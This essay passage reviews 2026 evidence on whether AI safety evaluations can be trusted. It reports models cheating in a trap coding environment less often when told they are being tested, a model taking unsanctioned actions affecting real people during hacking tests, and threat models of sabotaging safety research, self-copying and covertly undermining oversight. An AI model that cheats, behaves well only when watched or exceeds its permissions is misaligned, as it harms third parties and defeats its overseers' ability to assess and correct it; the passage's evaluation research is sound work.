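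In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a coding environment designed to tempt models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The environment was also an obvious trap, so 34% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

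A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic found, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. A tester who had stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing none. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being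 tested. Test results alone cannot settle this, because the models would behave well in tests either way.

Examining a model's internal activity might help show whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic has automated investigators examine the internal activity behind a model's answers, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of being tested influenced its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A useful experiment would suppress the internal signs of test awareness and measure how much more often the model misbehaves.

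The strongest argument for inspecting a model's internals is that the model may have less control over its computations than over its answers. But inspection depends on researchers knowing what to look for and on their tools working as well on dangerous inputs as on safe ones. Experiments on emergent misalignment found at least two different internal patterns, so a detector for one may miss the other. Carlsmith adds that very capable systems may use concepts that humans cannot understand.

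### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these forms of assurance. It considers whether a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to cause catastrophic harm, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The company argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably catch most harmful actions in time.

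Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, the lack of evidence for severe misalignment is reassuring. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before testing, and testing would expose such a model 95% of the time, finding no evidence lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If testing would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. The report lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread test awareness among the ways its argument could fail. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests when it published the report.

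In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

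Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because models are limited in what they can do, and this reason will not last because developers are working to remove those limits. A better safety argument would have to hold for a model that could cause a catastrophe if it tried.

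Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access during development, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A test of the final version would come too late to prevent them.

### Training that continues in use

Developers can also keep training a model after release. The best argument for this is that real use supplies the inputs that testing missed. If people notice failures and developers train on them, the training distribution moves towards the distribution of use, and the largest ratio q(x)/t(x) falls.

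A guarantee based on continued learning requires that mistakes are visible, that people survive them and that future use resembles past use. If an AI takeover succeeds the first time, there is no later chance to learn from it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies agents that learn when to put good conduct ahead of finishing a task. An agent that keeps learning eventually does better overall than the best simple fixed rule, but it can do worse early on or in particular situations. The paper assumes that situations recur and that the agent can tell them apart and observe accurately which conduct is rewarded. It also treats human judgments as the standard, even when they are faulty.

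An update that corrects one mistake could weaken a safeguard elsewhere, just as fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Each update also produces a new model, so the old model's 10,000 clean tests no longer strictly apply. Engineers can justify relying on those results if they can show that the update changed the model's behaviour very little, including on untested inputs.
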